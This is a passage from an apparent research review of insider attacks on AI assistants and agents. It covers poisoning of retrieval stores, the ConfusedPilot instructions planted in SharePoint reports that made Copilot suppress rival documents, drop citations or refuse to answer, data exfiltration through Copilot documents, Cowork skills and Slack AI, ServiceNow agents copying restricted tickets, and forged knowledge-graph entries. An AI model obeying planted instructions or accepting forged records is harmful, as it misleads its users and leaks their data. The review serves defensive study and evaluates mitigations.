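Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether combining vector search with keyword search makes poisoning harder. The combined score of a document *d* for a question *q* was

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the vector similarity and $\hat{b}$ is the score from BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents higher when they contain the question's words, especially rare ones. For each question, Thornton rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the vector similarity counts.

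The attack used two documents that work together, so Thornton counted a retrieval only when both reached the top five. An algorithm swapped words in each document to raise its vector similarity. Vector search alone retrieved both documents in 19 of 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 documents from a computer security question-and-answer site. Combined search retrieved both in none of the 50, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

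The algorithm optimized only one of the two scores, vector similarity. It can raise that score with words that never occur in the question, but those words add nothing to the BM25 keyword score. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a document built this way might score 1.0 on vectors and 0.1 on keywords, for a total of 0.55. A genuine page with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 would total 0.80 and rank higher.

When Thornton changed the algorithm to optimize both scores, both documents reached the top five in all 25 trials at every weight. This second test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the planted ones had less competition. Thornton still reports overall success of 20–44%, because that measure also requires the planted documents to stay out of the results for most harmless questions.

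Combined search stopped the attack that ignored keywords, but the results don't show that it holds back an attacker who takes them into account. Thornton concludes that it makes attacks considerably harder by comparing that 20–44% with the 38% for vector search alone. However, the 38% counts only retrieval, and on the stricter measure the original attack against vector search succeeded in just 6% of cases. Giving keywords more weight even helped the attacker who accounted for them, raising the success rate from 20% at $\alpha = 0.7$ to 44% at $\alpha = 0.3$.

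Other results are consistent with this. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, the original attack got both documents retrieved in all 25 trials, with or without keyword search. Hu and colleagues report near-perfect retrieval of their planted texts by a keyword-only retriever and an open-source engine that combines both methods. PoisonedRAG's black-box texts contain the whole question, so they should also rank well in keyword search.

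An insider also has less need to keep a planted document from being retrieved for other questions, because nobody would be surprised to see a page about the printing supplier come up for every question about that supplier.

### How far the experiments describe an insider

The attacker in most of these studies is an outsider. Zou and colleagues mention an insider poisoning a company's private database as one example, but their attacker can neither read the store nor query the system. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) counts anyone who can edit a shared wiki as a potential attacker, but assumes that the attacker knows only the target question and has only write permission. This understates the access of most employees, who can also read the wiki and use the assistant.

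Some measurements support two of the insider's advantages, and the evidence for a third is mixed. The clearest advantage is being able to test attacks on the assistant. Zhang and colleagues first used one fixed pair of tags for every question and succeeded for 50% of the Natural Questions targets with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they allowed up to 25 queries per question to find tags that worked, success rose to 88%. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts, which an employee with access to the assistant also has. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) bases its whole method on such access. The attacker asks the assistant six questions to learn which claims and sources it relies on, then writes a single document.

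Knowing how colleagues phrase a question also helps an insider, though estimates of how much vary widely. In Zou and colleagues' own tests, which used five planted texts per question, rephrasing the question lowered PoisonedRAG's black-box success rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. Hu and colleagues measured losses several times larger for PoisonedRAG and other earlier methods.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the retriever helps an attacker. Thornton tried to poison a collection of 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted documents tuned for other collections failed in all three scenarios, while documents tuned with the target system's embedding model ranked first or second in all three. This suggests a large advantage, but only weakly, because there were just three scenarios and the collection and the embedding model changed at the same time. In Zou and colleagues'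 much larger experiment, having the retriever's parameters made little difference. The white-box attack succeeded for 97%, 94% and 90% of questions on the three collections, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for the black-box attack. An attacker who already knows the question seems to gain little from knowing the retriever, at least when planting five texts.

An insider's other advantages are inferred, since none of these experiments measured them. An insider can read the store, see which pages compete with the planted one, and notice when the correct answer appears on just one page that hardly anyone opens. The experiments also didn't test changes to existing pages. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume attackers who can only add documents. *DenialRAG* (2026) considers an attacker who modifies a document, and lists company wikis among the possible targets.

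The ability to edit existing pages is probably the insider's greatest advantage. In the worked example, the contractor had to write a page that outranked the supplier list. A colleague with permission to edit the list could instead change one number in it. The list already met the retrieval condition, and after the edit it would still score about 0.71 and rank fifth. Once the system indexed the change, the assistant would find only the false number.

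The questions in these experiments also differ from office questions. A model may know from training who won the World Cup, and that knowledge can lead it to reject a false passage. Zou and colleagues saw this in some failed attacks, where the planted text mentioned the correct answer and the model gave that answer instead. No model learned a private supplier's account number in training, so it can't contradict a false one from memory. A company is also likely to have fewer pages on a narrow topic than Wikipedia has, which lowers the score a planted page must beat. But company drives are full of old copies, and three outdated versions of the supplier list might keep the correct number in the model's context.

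Agents may be harder to mislead than these headline figures suggest. Zou and colleagues also attacked a simple agent that decided what to search for, and success fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. Retrieving more passages also lowers the success rate, although it was still 41% on HotpotQA with 50 passages retrieved and five planted texts. The language models in all these studies are no longer the latest, and newer ones may weigh conflicting passages better. That would affect the generation condition but not the ranking, which a separate embedding model handles.

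### Why an ordinary page is enough

Some of these attacks contain strange wording because an outsider who can't see the competing pages adds extra text to push the retrieval score as high as possible. A page about the right subject may not need that text.

Zou and colleagues tested something close to this when they planted only the short false passages, without the text normally added to get them retrieved. The retriever still selected 99% of them from the HotpotQA collection of 5.2 million passages, 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO. The passages ranked well because they were about the subject of the question, as any useful answer would be.

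A normal supplier page has the same qualities. Its title contains the supplier's name and the words "bank account" appear near the number, so it matches the clerk's question in both meaning and vocabulary. Adding keyword search would therefore raise its rank. Good wiki practice also helps the page get retrieved, because a short page on one subject, unlike a long list of suppliers, keeps its meaning when software splits documents into passages.

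## Planted instructions in shared documents

When a false page reaches the model's context, the correct page may already be there. RoyChowdhury and colleagues built their 2024 study around this difficulty. The study appears to be the first to treat an employee as the attacker against a commercial AI assistant, in this case Microsoft 365 Copilot reading documents from SharePoint. They named their attacks ConfusedPilot, after the confused deputy problem.

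In one example, a fictional company sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report on the last quarter. Revenue rose between 25% and 65% in each of the region's three districts, and she plans to expand into a fourth. Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales and bases his decision on the answer. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, has no say in that decision and wants the company to leave the region. She can save documents to the company drive and share them with Bob, and she doesn't need edit access to Alice's report to manipulate Copilot's answer.

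### A false report on its own

Eve starts by writing a report with nearly the same title and layout as Alice's. In her version, revenue fell in all three districts, so the company is closing its operations there.

When Bob asks about jacket sales, Copilot retrieves both reports. It gives Eve's version first, adds that a report by Alice shows the opposite, and links to both. RoyChowdhury and colleagues count this as a failed attack, because Bob would probably suspect that one report was false and would see who wrote each. They didn't test this on real directors, and a hurried one might stop reading halfway, though a single question to Alice would still expose Eve.

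In the printing example, the contractor's false page pushed the only correct account number out of the retrieved passages. Alice's report is harder to displace because it is entirely about jacket sales and ranks about as high as Eve's. Eve needs another way to keep Alice's report out of the answer.

### What the added text did

She does so by adding a sentence to her report that is addressed to Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested sentences with three different effects.

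One kind of planted instruction was a claim that Eve's report took precedence over every other document on the subject. Copilot then gave Bob only Eve's figures, with a link to her report. Alice's report was still in the context, but Copilot left it out of the answer. The instruction worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document.

Eve's name was still on the source, so the researchers added a request not to cite the report, using privacy as the excuse. Copilot then gave the false figures without a link. The researchers argue that a missing link can make an answer more convincing, since the reader may assume the figures come from Copilot's own knowledge. A careful director would reject an answer without a source, but then couldn't use Copilot for this question.

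The last kind of planted instruction called the report confidential. Copilot refused to answer and cited security policy, although Alice's report itself had no such label, so a safeguard for sensitive material blocked a legitimate answer. This is the crudest of the three effects, because Bob knows he has no answer and can look for the report himself. It might suit an employee who only wants to make a subject hard to find.

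These attacks take much less preparation than PoisonedRAG, where the attacker wrote separate texts for each target question. One fixed sentence affects every question for which Copilot retrieves the document. But the sentence is more conspicuous than a planted fact, because a colleague who opened the report would wonder why it contained orders to an AI.

### One channel for instructions and data

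The attacks work because the model receives Microsoft's instructions, Bob's question and the retrieved passages in one context. After SharePoint confirms that Bob may open Eve's report, nothing else checks it. Copilot can name the author of each report, but nothing in the procedure gives Bob's words more authority than Eve's. A planted sentence about which sources to prefer resembles a reasonable user request, so the model follows it.

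Copilot can't simply ignore every instruction in a document, because staff may want it to follow some of them, such as those on a procedures page. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of Bob asking Copilot to use a tutorial on sales summaries. The tutorial and Eve's sentence can have the same grammatical form, and the text alone may not reveal which one Bob wanted Copilot to follow.

The Stack, a technology news site, asked specialists about the study, and they disagreed on what to do. Peter Garraghan, who heads the security company Mindgard, said that separating data from instructions is hard without making the model less able to use the information. David Sancho of Trend Micro preferred to restrict the store so that staff can't freely add instructions for the model. That would have stopped Eve, but it would also exclude much of what employees write, which is the material companies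 buy Copilot to search.

### How fast an edit takes effect

The researchers also measured how long a planted document takes to change Copilot's answers. They filled a SharePoint drive with text from HotpotQA, added genuine and malicious documents on one topic, and asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until the answer changed.

| Effect of the planted text | 1 malicious, 100 benign | 10 malicious, 100 benign | 5 malicious, 500 benign | 50 malicious, 500 benign |
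|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses other documents | 74 s | 84 s | 336 s | 406 s |
| Removes the citation | 213 s | 262 s | 623 s | 687 s |
| Blocks any answer | 284 s | 374 s | 672 s | 712 s |
| Removes the citation, with suppression already working | 38 s | 43 s | 87 s | 107 s |
| Blocks any answer, with suppression already working | 57 s | 62 s | 104 s | 138 s |

Even the slowest attack took effect in under twelve minutes. If an administrator reviewed new documents once a day, Copilot could have used Eve's report for hours before anyone looked at it.

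Planting ten times as many malicious documents lengthened the delay for suppression by between 5% and 65%, depending on how many benign documents there were. Enlarging the whole collection had a greater effect. The delay became more than four times as long when the collection grew from 100 benign documents and one malicious one to 500 and five. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute this to indexing, since Copilot has more relevant documents to process. However, they added the benign documents for the experiment. A company's older files would already be in the index, so the delay there could be shorter.

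When the attacker, Eve, could open only 250 of the 500 benign documents, suppression with five malicious documents took 587 seconds instead of 336. It isn't clear why Eve's reading rights should affect how soon Copilot changes its answer to Bob.

### After the document is gone

Eve can try to hide the attack by deleting the report. Copilot searches an index that it updates at intervals, so it kept using a deleted report for about 42 seconds. During this time, Bob would get the false figures with a link to a page that no longer exists. When the attacker kept the document and removed only the false text, Copilot kept using that text for about 74 seconds.

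Forty-two seconds is too short to help Eve much unless she knows exactly when Bob will ask. The deletion matters more for answers Bob has already received, because he can no longer open their source. The delay also affects confidentiality, because Copilot kept using a genuine document for 164 seconds after its deletion, long enough for someone to extract a secret that a colleague had shared by mistake and quickly removed.

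The false figures can last much longer if Bob, a director, pastes Copilot's answer into a planning memo on the company drive. When another manager asks about jacket sales, Copilot may retrieve the memo and repeat the false figures. Eve can then delete her report, and the figures will remain in the memo. The memo contains no planted instruction, so a search for suspicious instructions would miss it. Its history would lead to Bob, who may not know where the figures came from if Copilot gave no citation.

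RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this spread as a scenario and did not measure how far a false figure travels through a company. They did confirm that an attacker can combine two of the steps by suppressing the true report and then deleting the false one. Copilot limited the damage slightly because it would not write a new document from a deleted report. If the attacker instead removed only the false text from the report, Copilot would still write a new document from it for about 39 seconds. These limits do not apply to a person who copies an answer by hand.

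### Limits of the study

The experiments cover one product at one time, and Microsoft has changed Copilot since. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report delays and list three or four wordings for each effect, but they don't say how many attempts they made or how many failed. A company therefore can't use the study to estimate its risk.

The sample answers also match neither report on revenue in the northern district. Eve's report put it at $1.1 million, down 65%, and Alice's put it at $11.1 million, up 65%, but Copilot's printed answers give $11.1 million, down 65%. Either Copilot blended the two reports, and so had not fully suppressed Alice's, or the researchers miscopied the answers.

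The study is good evidence that, in 2024, an employee with ordinary permissions could make Copilot hide a colleague's document. How often this would have worked is unknown.

### What Microsoft has changed

Indirect prompt injection was among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that researchers reported to Microsoft (2025). One of Microsoft's defences, Spotlighting, marks text from outside sources, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to obey the marked text. Another, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained to recognize known attacks. Microsoft acknowledges that both can fail, so it also blocks known routes for sending data out and asks users to approve some actions.

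These measures would help only partly against Eve. If Spotlighting worked every time, Copilot would ignore her claim that her report takes precedence and show Bob both reports, as it did in the failed attack, but her false figures would still be in the answer. Blocking the routes for sending out stolen data would make no difference, because she isn't stealing any.

Microsoft also notes in its security overview for Copilot that a successful injection can reach only what the user can reach. This limits the damage, but a junior employee who targets a director could still exploit the director's permissions.

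Misleading answers also fit poorly into Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability, which covers injections that have a security impact, such as stolen data or unintended actions. The company's severity guide rates an injection that steals another user's data as critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and as important if the victim has to click. The guide also lists manipulation of the output. Eve's attack would fit that category, and the harm would come from a business decision that Bob made himself. Microsoft (2026) recognized that manipulated summaries can subtly influence decisions even when the AI sends no data anywhere.

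Two additions from 2026 deal with email. One makes Microsoft's email security service treat messages containing prompt injections as phishing and quarantine them before they reach a mailbox. It was due for general release in early September, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The other lets administrators stop Copilot from using external email in its answers. Both make sense because anyone can send an email, but neither would examine a report that Eve saved to SharePoint.

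### Copilot in 2025 and 2026

In later tests, shared documents could still take control of Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of work presented at a hacker conference, describes a Word document containing hidden instructions. When the victim opened the document and typed a greeting to Copilot, it searched the victim's mailbox for a particular email and displayed a preview that sent the email's contents to the researcher's server. The victim didn't have to click anything. The attack worked in Excel and in the desktop and online versions of Word.

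The researcher reported the problem in October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on March 5, 2026. A related attack used a document to plant false notes in Copilot's memory, which affected later conversations. Microsoft reported fixing that flaw in December 2025. When the researcher retried older tricks before the talk, Copilot refused some of them.

Embrace The Red, like David C, doubts that anyone can repair the models themselves, and explains that vendors therefore mostly block the routes by which data leaves. They have to do this repeatedly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, SearchLeak, another critical flaw in Copilot that Microsoft fixed in 2026, also sent data out through the way Copilot displayed its answers. The attack began with a crafted link, so it needed no planted document.

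These researchers were trying to steal data and did not repeat the experiment with the sales reports, so their results don't show whether Copilot is now better at ignoring a sentence like Eve's. The results do show that a document shared by a colleague could direct Copilot's actions more than a year after the ConfusedPilot study.

### Slack AI and the private channel

Other products have let someone with a junior account reach a colleague's data. Slack AI uses a company's chat messages to answer questions. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* how one employee could use it to obtain another's secrets. In PromptArmor's example, the victim has stored an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. The attacker can't see that channel but can create a public one and post an instruction there.

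When the victim asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves the private message and the attacker's public one. It then follows the attacker's instruction and shows a fake error message with a link to log in again. The link contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or exactly where the victim keeps it.

The victim did not have to join the public channel or know that it existed. The attacker was its only member, and colleagues would see it only if they searched for it. Slack AI cited only the victim's own message as its source. In a second demonstration, the victim asked for a summary of a manager's messages and received a phishing link, and this time Slack AI cited the attacker's post. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, which makes them a poor way to trace an attack.

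Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that all workspace members are meant to be able to search public channels. This addressed read access, but the attack depended on write access. PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack announced a patch the next day. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Salesforce, Slack's owner, described the attacker as someone with an existing account in the same workspace and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

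### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

Slack AI could only produce an answer, and the victim still had to click. In ServiceNow, which companies use to manage support tickets and other records, agents can act on their own. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested them with an account that could create tickets but could not read anyone else's.

Costello used this low-privileged account to file a ticket whose description instructed an agent to copy the contents of another, restricted ticket into this one and to enlist other agents if it needed help. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the ticket. ServiceNow's software found an agent that could edit records, and that agent made the copy. Costello then opened the ticket from the same account and read the restricted text.

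This closely resembles Hardy's compiler. By default, the agents work with the permissions of whoever starts the task, in this case the administrator, not whoever wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role, which would let an attacker gain lasting control of the system with one planted ticket.

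ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Agents deployed in the same place can find and recruit each other by default, even if the administrator never planned for them to cooperate.

The attack requires tools that run without supervision. AppOmni recommends that a person approve any step that changes records or sends email, and that companies separate harmless agents from powerful ones. The firm sells monitoring software for such agents, but companies can follow both recommendations using ServiceNow's own settings. Costello chose the agents for the demonstration, so the demonstration doesn't show how many companies have a vulnerable combination of agents.

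### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which customers could try in a preview program in 2026, can do more than the assistant Bob used. With its user's permissions, it can send email, post messages in Teams (Microsoft's chat program) and reorganize files. Users can extend it with skills, which are files of instructions that Cowork loads automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive (their personal storage space).

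PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an 81-line skill with five malicious lines. The victim asked Cowork to review the week's work, which activated the skill. Cowork collected links that let anyone download the victim's recent files, then sent the victim a Teams message. Opening the message passed the links to the attacker. Cowork normally asks for approval before sending messages, but not before messaging its own user, so it sent this one without approval.

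The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models available to Cowork in the test. That model searched more thoroughly for recent documents and so leaked more of them. Five trials are too few to estimate a precise success rate, but they show that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

In this demonstration the victim had downloaded the skill from the internet, so the attacker was an outsider. An insider has a more direct route, because anyone who can write to a user's OneDrive can plant a skill there that applies to every Cowork session the user runs, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026). PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* notes that colleagues can also share skills within a company. PromptArmor did not test either route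 with an employee's account, but the agent would load the same kind of file.

Skills are harder to defend than Eve's report because they are supposed to contain instructions. Microsoft does not validate user-written skills, and PromptArmor advises companies to have an administrator approve each one before anyone uses it.

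## False facts in a trusted data store

A record that only states something false would get through even if an administrator approved every skill and filtered out every planted instruction. The attack can fail if the model also reads the genuine record, as in the ConfusedPilot study, where Copilot showed both the false and the genuine sales reports. A database that answers exact queries can remove that protection because it may return only the false record.

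In May 2026, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, half of whom work at Microsoft, published an attack on such a database, a knowledge graph of a company's code that AI agents query to answer programmers' questions. The graph has about 42 million nodes, which represent things such as functions (named pieces of a program) and software packages. Edges between the nodes record relations, such as one function calling another.

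The attacker can be any authenticated user who can write to the graph. That includes anyone who can sign in to the agents' tools, because the tools share one database session. The attacker can add, change or delete entries without changing the agent, its instructions or its tools. Changing the code would normally require a colleague's approval and leave the attacker's name in the code's history, but changing the graph requires no review and leaves no trace in that history.

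### The definition and its five conditions

The researchers call the attack oracle poisoning because agents treat the graph as an oracle, a source whose answers need no checking. Let $G = (V, E, P)$ be a graph with nodes $V$, edges $E$ and a function $P$ that gives each entry's properties, such as the date of its last review. An agent $A$ queries the graph through a tool protocol $T$ and reaches the conclusion $A(T(G))$. The attacker turns $G$ into

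$$G' = (V \cup V_p,\; E \cup E_p,\; P')$$

The subscript $p$ marks the planted nodes and edges, and $P'$ contains any altered properties. The attack succeeds when

$$A(T(G')) \neq A(T(G))$$

and the agent's reasoning from $G'$ is internally consistent, so checking its logic would reveal no mistake. The formula leaves out deletion, although the attacker can delete entries too, and removing the record of a known flaw could mislead an agent just as well.

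Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five conditions that make a system vulnerable. Agents query a structured data store, and people can write to it because the tools share one set of credentials. There is no record of where individual entries came from. Agents treat query results as true, and nothing checks the store against the authoritative source, which in this case is the code. A supplier database used by an accounts agent could easily meet all five conditions.

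The researchers judged from public documentation that one other code assistant, Sourcegraph's Cody, also meets all five conditions and that three more partly meet them. They did not attack any of these products. An organization can change four of the conditions itself. The remaining condition, how readily the agents accept what they read, depends mostly on the model, and most of the experiments measured it.

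### The function that did not exist

SQL injection is an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a badly written program runs them. One way to prevent it is to clean the input before it reaches the database. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added three functions to the graph and linked them in sequence. The first receives a user's request, the second cleans the input and the third runs the database query. The cleaning function did not exist in the company's code.

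Before the edit, an agent that looked up this path found nothing and said it couldn't confirm that anything cleaned the input. After the edit, it followed the links, found the cleaning function and reported that the risk "appears to be mitigated". A security reviewer who relied on that answer might dismiss the path and leave the flaw unfixed.

In a follow-up, the agent also searched the company's work items, which record planned and finished tasks, and found no sign of the function. It reasoned that teams don't record every code change as a work item, and kept its conclusion.

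The function that receives the request was also planted, so the agent found nothing before the edit. The experiment therefore shows what agents do with a false record when no true one exists, but not whether they would rely on it over a true one in the same graph.

Five more attacks targeted other kinds of question. In one, the agent reported a fake package, version 99.0.1, as the latest release and gave an address the attacker controlled. In another, it reported that a monitoring account was collecting security events, when the events were going to the attacker. The five attacks that added entries needed only 19 nodes in total, or one in every 2.2 million. The researchers ran these five on the live graph with the company's permission and deleted the nodes afterwards.

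### 269 of 269 trials

The main experiment showed the invented function to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each. The researchers gave each model a tool for querying the graph, asked whether SQL injection was mitigated on the path, and told it to answer yes or no with a brief justification. The tool returned the same planted functions for every query. A second run with a real graph database gave nearly identical results.

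One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. Thirty acceptances in 30 trials don't prove that a model would always accept it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which thirty acceptances in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{30} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.884$$

The true rate for any one of these models could thus be as low as about 88%. The models also accepted the fake package in all 270 trials, so the result doesn't depend on one story about SQL injection.

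### When agents were less easily misled

The 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends on a scoring decision. Six of its 30 answers accepted the claim but added caveats, and the raters first classed them as mixed. The researchers then counted them as acceptances because the caveats were general recommendations unrelated to the data's reliability. Without those six, the rate is 80%. The looser count seems fair, since someone reading those answers would still conclude that the flaw was fixed.

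The wording of the question made a much larger difference. When the researchers asked three models to analyse the function's security in general, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues defend the yes/no question as the most common kind of agent query, but give no usage data to support this. The lower figures don't prove that the models detected the forgery, because a model can hedge in an open-ended answer. An agent paying an invoice can't hedge, because it must choose an account number.

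The quality of the forgery mattered as well. The researchers tested four levels with the data coming through the tool.

| Forgery | What gave it away or made it convincing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A suspicious name | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic | A reasonable name, but a detail such as the file type is wrong | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Competent | The usual naming style and a reference to OWASP, a well-known source of security guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
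| Expert | Invented code reviews, security tests and audits as well | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers describe this scoring as strict, which is hard to reconcile with the strict figure of 80% they report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the competent forgery. It is still clear that crude forgeries generally fail, but employees already know the house naming style, which would help them write a competent one.

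Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found a similar pattern with web search. They put false values into the search results that 14 models received and counted how often those values appeared in the models' answers. A plausible wrong value, such as the name of a former chancellor in place of the current one, appeared 68% of the time, compared with 37% for an invented name or absurd number and 13% for an unrelated value.

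Agents also resisted when the planted content was visibly bad. In one attack, the graph presented insecure code, such as code with a password written into it, as the company's established pattern. Three models, tested ten times each, accepted it in only 0–20% of trials. They could recognize from their training that such code is unsafe, but training wouldn't help them recognize a false account number.

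The study did not compare agents with people, so we can't conclude from it that agents are more easily fooled than staff. A security analyst who saw the same query result might also have believed it. But agents can't be relied on to catch a competent forgery, and every programmer who asks about the same function or package would get the same false answer.

### Pasted text and tool results

GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when it was pasted into the prompt as text, but accepted it every time when it came through the tool. GPT-4o accepted it in every trial either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 97% of trials as pasted text and in all trials through the tool.

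Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 trusts the tool channel in a way it doesn't trust pasted text. That may be right, but their experiments don't establish the cause, because the two prompts differed in more than how they delivered the data. The pasted-text prompt had the model act as a security reviewer judging a list of functions. The tool prompt told it to use the graph to check the path, which implies that the graph contains the answer.

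Another set of pasted trials makes the explanation less certain. The planted names in these trials began with a prefix that marked them as test data, so that the researchers could find and delete them. GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted claim in all 20 trials with the prefix and in none of the 20 without it. A test label should make a model less likely to accept a claim, if it has any effect. This large a reversal suggests that a minor change in wording could flip GPT-5.1's answer to this prompt.

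For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers varied the delivery more systematically, testing 16 combinations with ten trials each. The model always accepted the claim when it came in the user's message. Acceptance fell below 100%, to as low as 40%, only when a tool message contained plain text instead of structured data. If anything, this model was less likely to accept the claim when it came through a tool.

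Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested the question directly on the newer Claude Opus 5 and found that it adopted a false code from plain text about as often as from a tool result, once the text was introduced as a record for the task. The model had to report which colour code belonged to an item, or abstain, and the only record naming the item gave a false code. In the first test, the model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when it came as a tool result and in 0 of 22 when it came as an earlier statement by the assistant. Bronder then told the model in advance to expect two records, one from the tool and one as ordinary text, and put the false code in one or the other. The model adopted it in 57 of 60 trials from the tool result and in all 60 from the text. This was one artificial task, but it removes a difference that remained in the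 comparison with GPT-5.1.

The effect also varies with the kind of tool. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content through a tool and from the user. The models adopted a program's false numerical output 40% of the time when it came through the tool and 2% of the time when the user supplied it. For false search results, the rates were 75% and 77%. Models may redo the arithmetic when a user supplies a number, but they can't calculate who holds an office. Training may also matter. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), which studied instructions instead of facts, found that models built for agent work discount instructions in tool descriptions much less than general models do.

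Models therefore don't consistently accept claims from tools more readily than claims in text. As Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also conclude, a model's rejection of a false record pasted into a chat window is little evidence of how the agent that staff actually use will behave. In a useful test, the tester plants the record in a copy of the store, lets the agent find it with its own tools, and asks the question in the several ways that staff would ask it. The test needs repeating when the vendor changes the model, because results differed greatly between versions in these experiments.

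### Changing a genuine entry

An attacker can alter existing entries in the graph without adding anything new. In the sixth attack, the researchers changed the properties of an entry for a function that runs database queries, marking the function as handling input safely and as reviewed by the security team. Three models accepted the altered properties in all 89 valid trials.

The researchers then showed the models two versions of the entry, a January version in which those properties were false or empty and a March version with the new values. The models still accepted the claim in 88 of 89 trials. A change history had worked better against the invented function. Agents that saw an earlier snapshot without the function identified it as a recent addition and flagged it as suspicious, though the researchers don't report how often.

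The difference is probably that an important safety function that suddenly appears needs an explanation, whereas an entry marked unsafe in January and safe in March looks like a routine repair. Programmers fix flaws and update the records all the time. The altered entry also describes a real function, so checking that the function exists would turn up nothing wrong. The two snapshots showed that the values had changed, but not who had changed them or whether anyone had changed the code.

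These trials used pasted text, as did the earlier ones in which GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the claim about the invented function in all 30 trials each. This time, both models accepted the altered properties almost every time. However, the questions differed. When the models saw only the current entry, the researchers asked whether "based on these properties" the problem had been addressed, which invites a yes. In a smaller test through the tool, each model accepted the altered properties in all ten trials. The researchers did not alter any genuine entry in the live graph.

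The printing supplier's bank details fit this pattern closely. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a history showing that the account number changed in March would look routine.

### Closing the way in

The simplest defence is to give the agents' tools read-only access to the database, so an attacker can't use them to write to the graph. Neo4j, the database in the study, supports read-only roles, and switching to one is typically a single configuration change. Read-only access works equally well for every model and raises no false alarms, because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

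Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues infer this protection from how the database works and report no trials of it. The protection covers only one route, since administrators and the program that imports the company's code can still write to the graph. Some agents also have good reasons to write to it and would need a separate arrangement. When the researchers checked the system again after their evaluation, all five conditions still held, including the open write access.

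### Checking against another source

A second source was the most promising defence for agents that had already read the false record. The researchers gave three models a tool for searching the actual code, which showed that the cleaning function didn't exist. Acceptance of the false claim fell from 100% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 25% for GPT-5-mini. The agent pointed out the contradiction in 15 of the 28 valid trials and rejected the claim in the graph in another 7.

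A second source is useful for checking a fact when the fact, if true, would have to appear there. A function that exists must appear in the code, but its absence from the work items proves little because lists of tasks are usually incomplete. So this result doesn't contradict the earlier follow-up, in which an agent found no trace of the function in the work items and still believed it existed.

The second source of evidence also has to be independent of the first. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) let agents read a falsified result from a data table and then gave them another chance to answer. When the new evidence was correct, agents that reviewed their earlier work got the right answer in 47 of 48 runs, and agents that started again did so in all 48. When the new evidence was also false, neither group got the right answer in any of its 48 runs.

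In that study, the data was falsified between the tool and the model while the table stayed correct, so querying again could help. An insider's edit changes the stored data, so a second query to the same graph would return the same false record. To defeat a comparison with the code, the attacker would also have to add a fake function to the repository, where a colleague would normally review it.

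An agent also has to use the second source. In a preliminary run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for checking the colour codes. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. The tool was free, always correct and suggested by the prompt, and most office agents can't count on having one like it.

### Warnings and prompts to doubt

Warnings in the system prompt (the standing instructions from the agent's developer) had no measurable effect. The researchers told models to verify every tool result independently or to treat all external data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged the warning in their reasoning and then accepted the false data. This may be partly because an agent whose only tool is the graph has little to check the data against.

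Yang and colleagues had slightly more success with an instruction to check conflicting results through further tool use. The instruction reduced adoption of false search results from 75% to 70% and of false program output from 40% to 30%, with almost no loss of accuracy on correct results. Labelling search results as low-reliability also lowered adoption of false ones to 70%.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also challenged the agent after it had answered. With a specific prompt, they named the invented function and asked whether an attacker might have planted it. With a general prompt, they asked only whether any of the data might be unreliable. The table shows how often the agents then expressed doubt.

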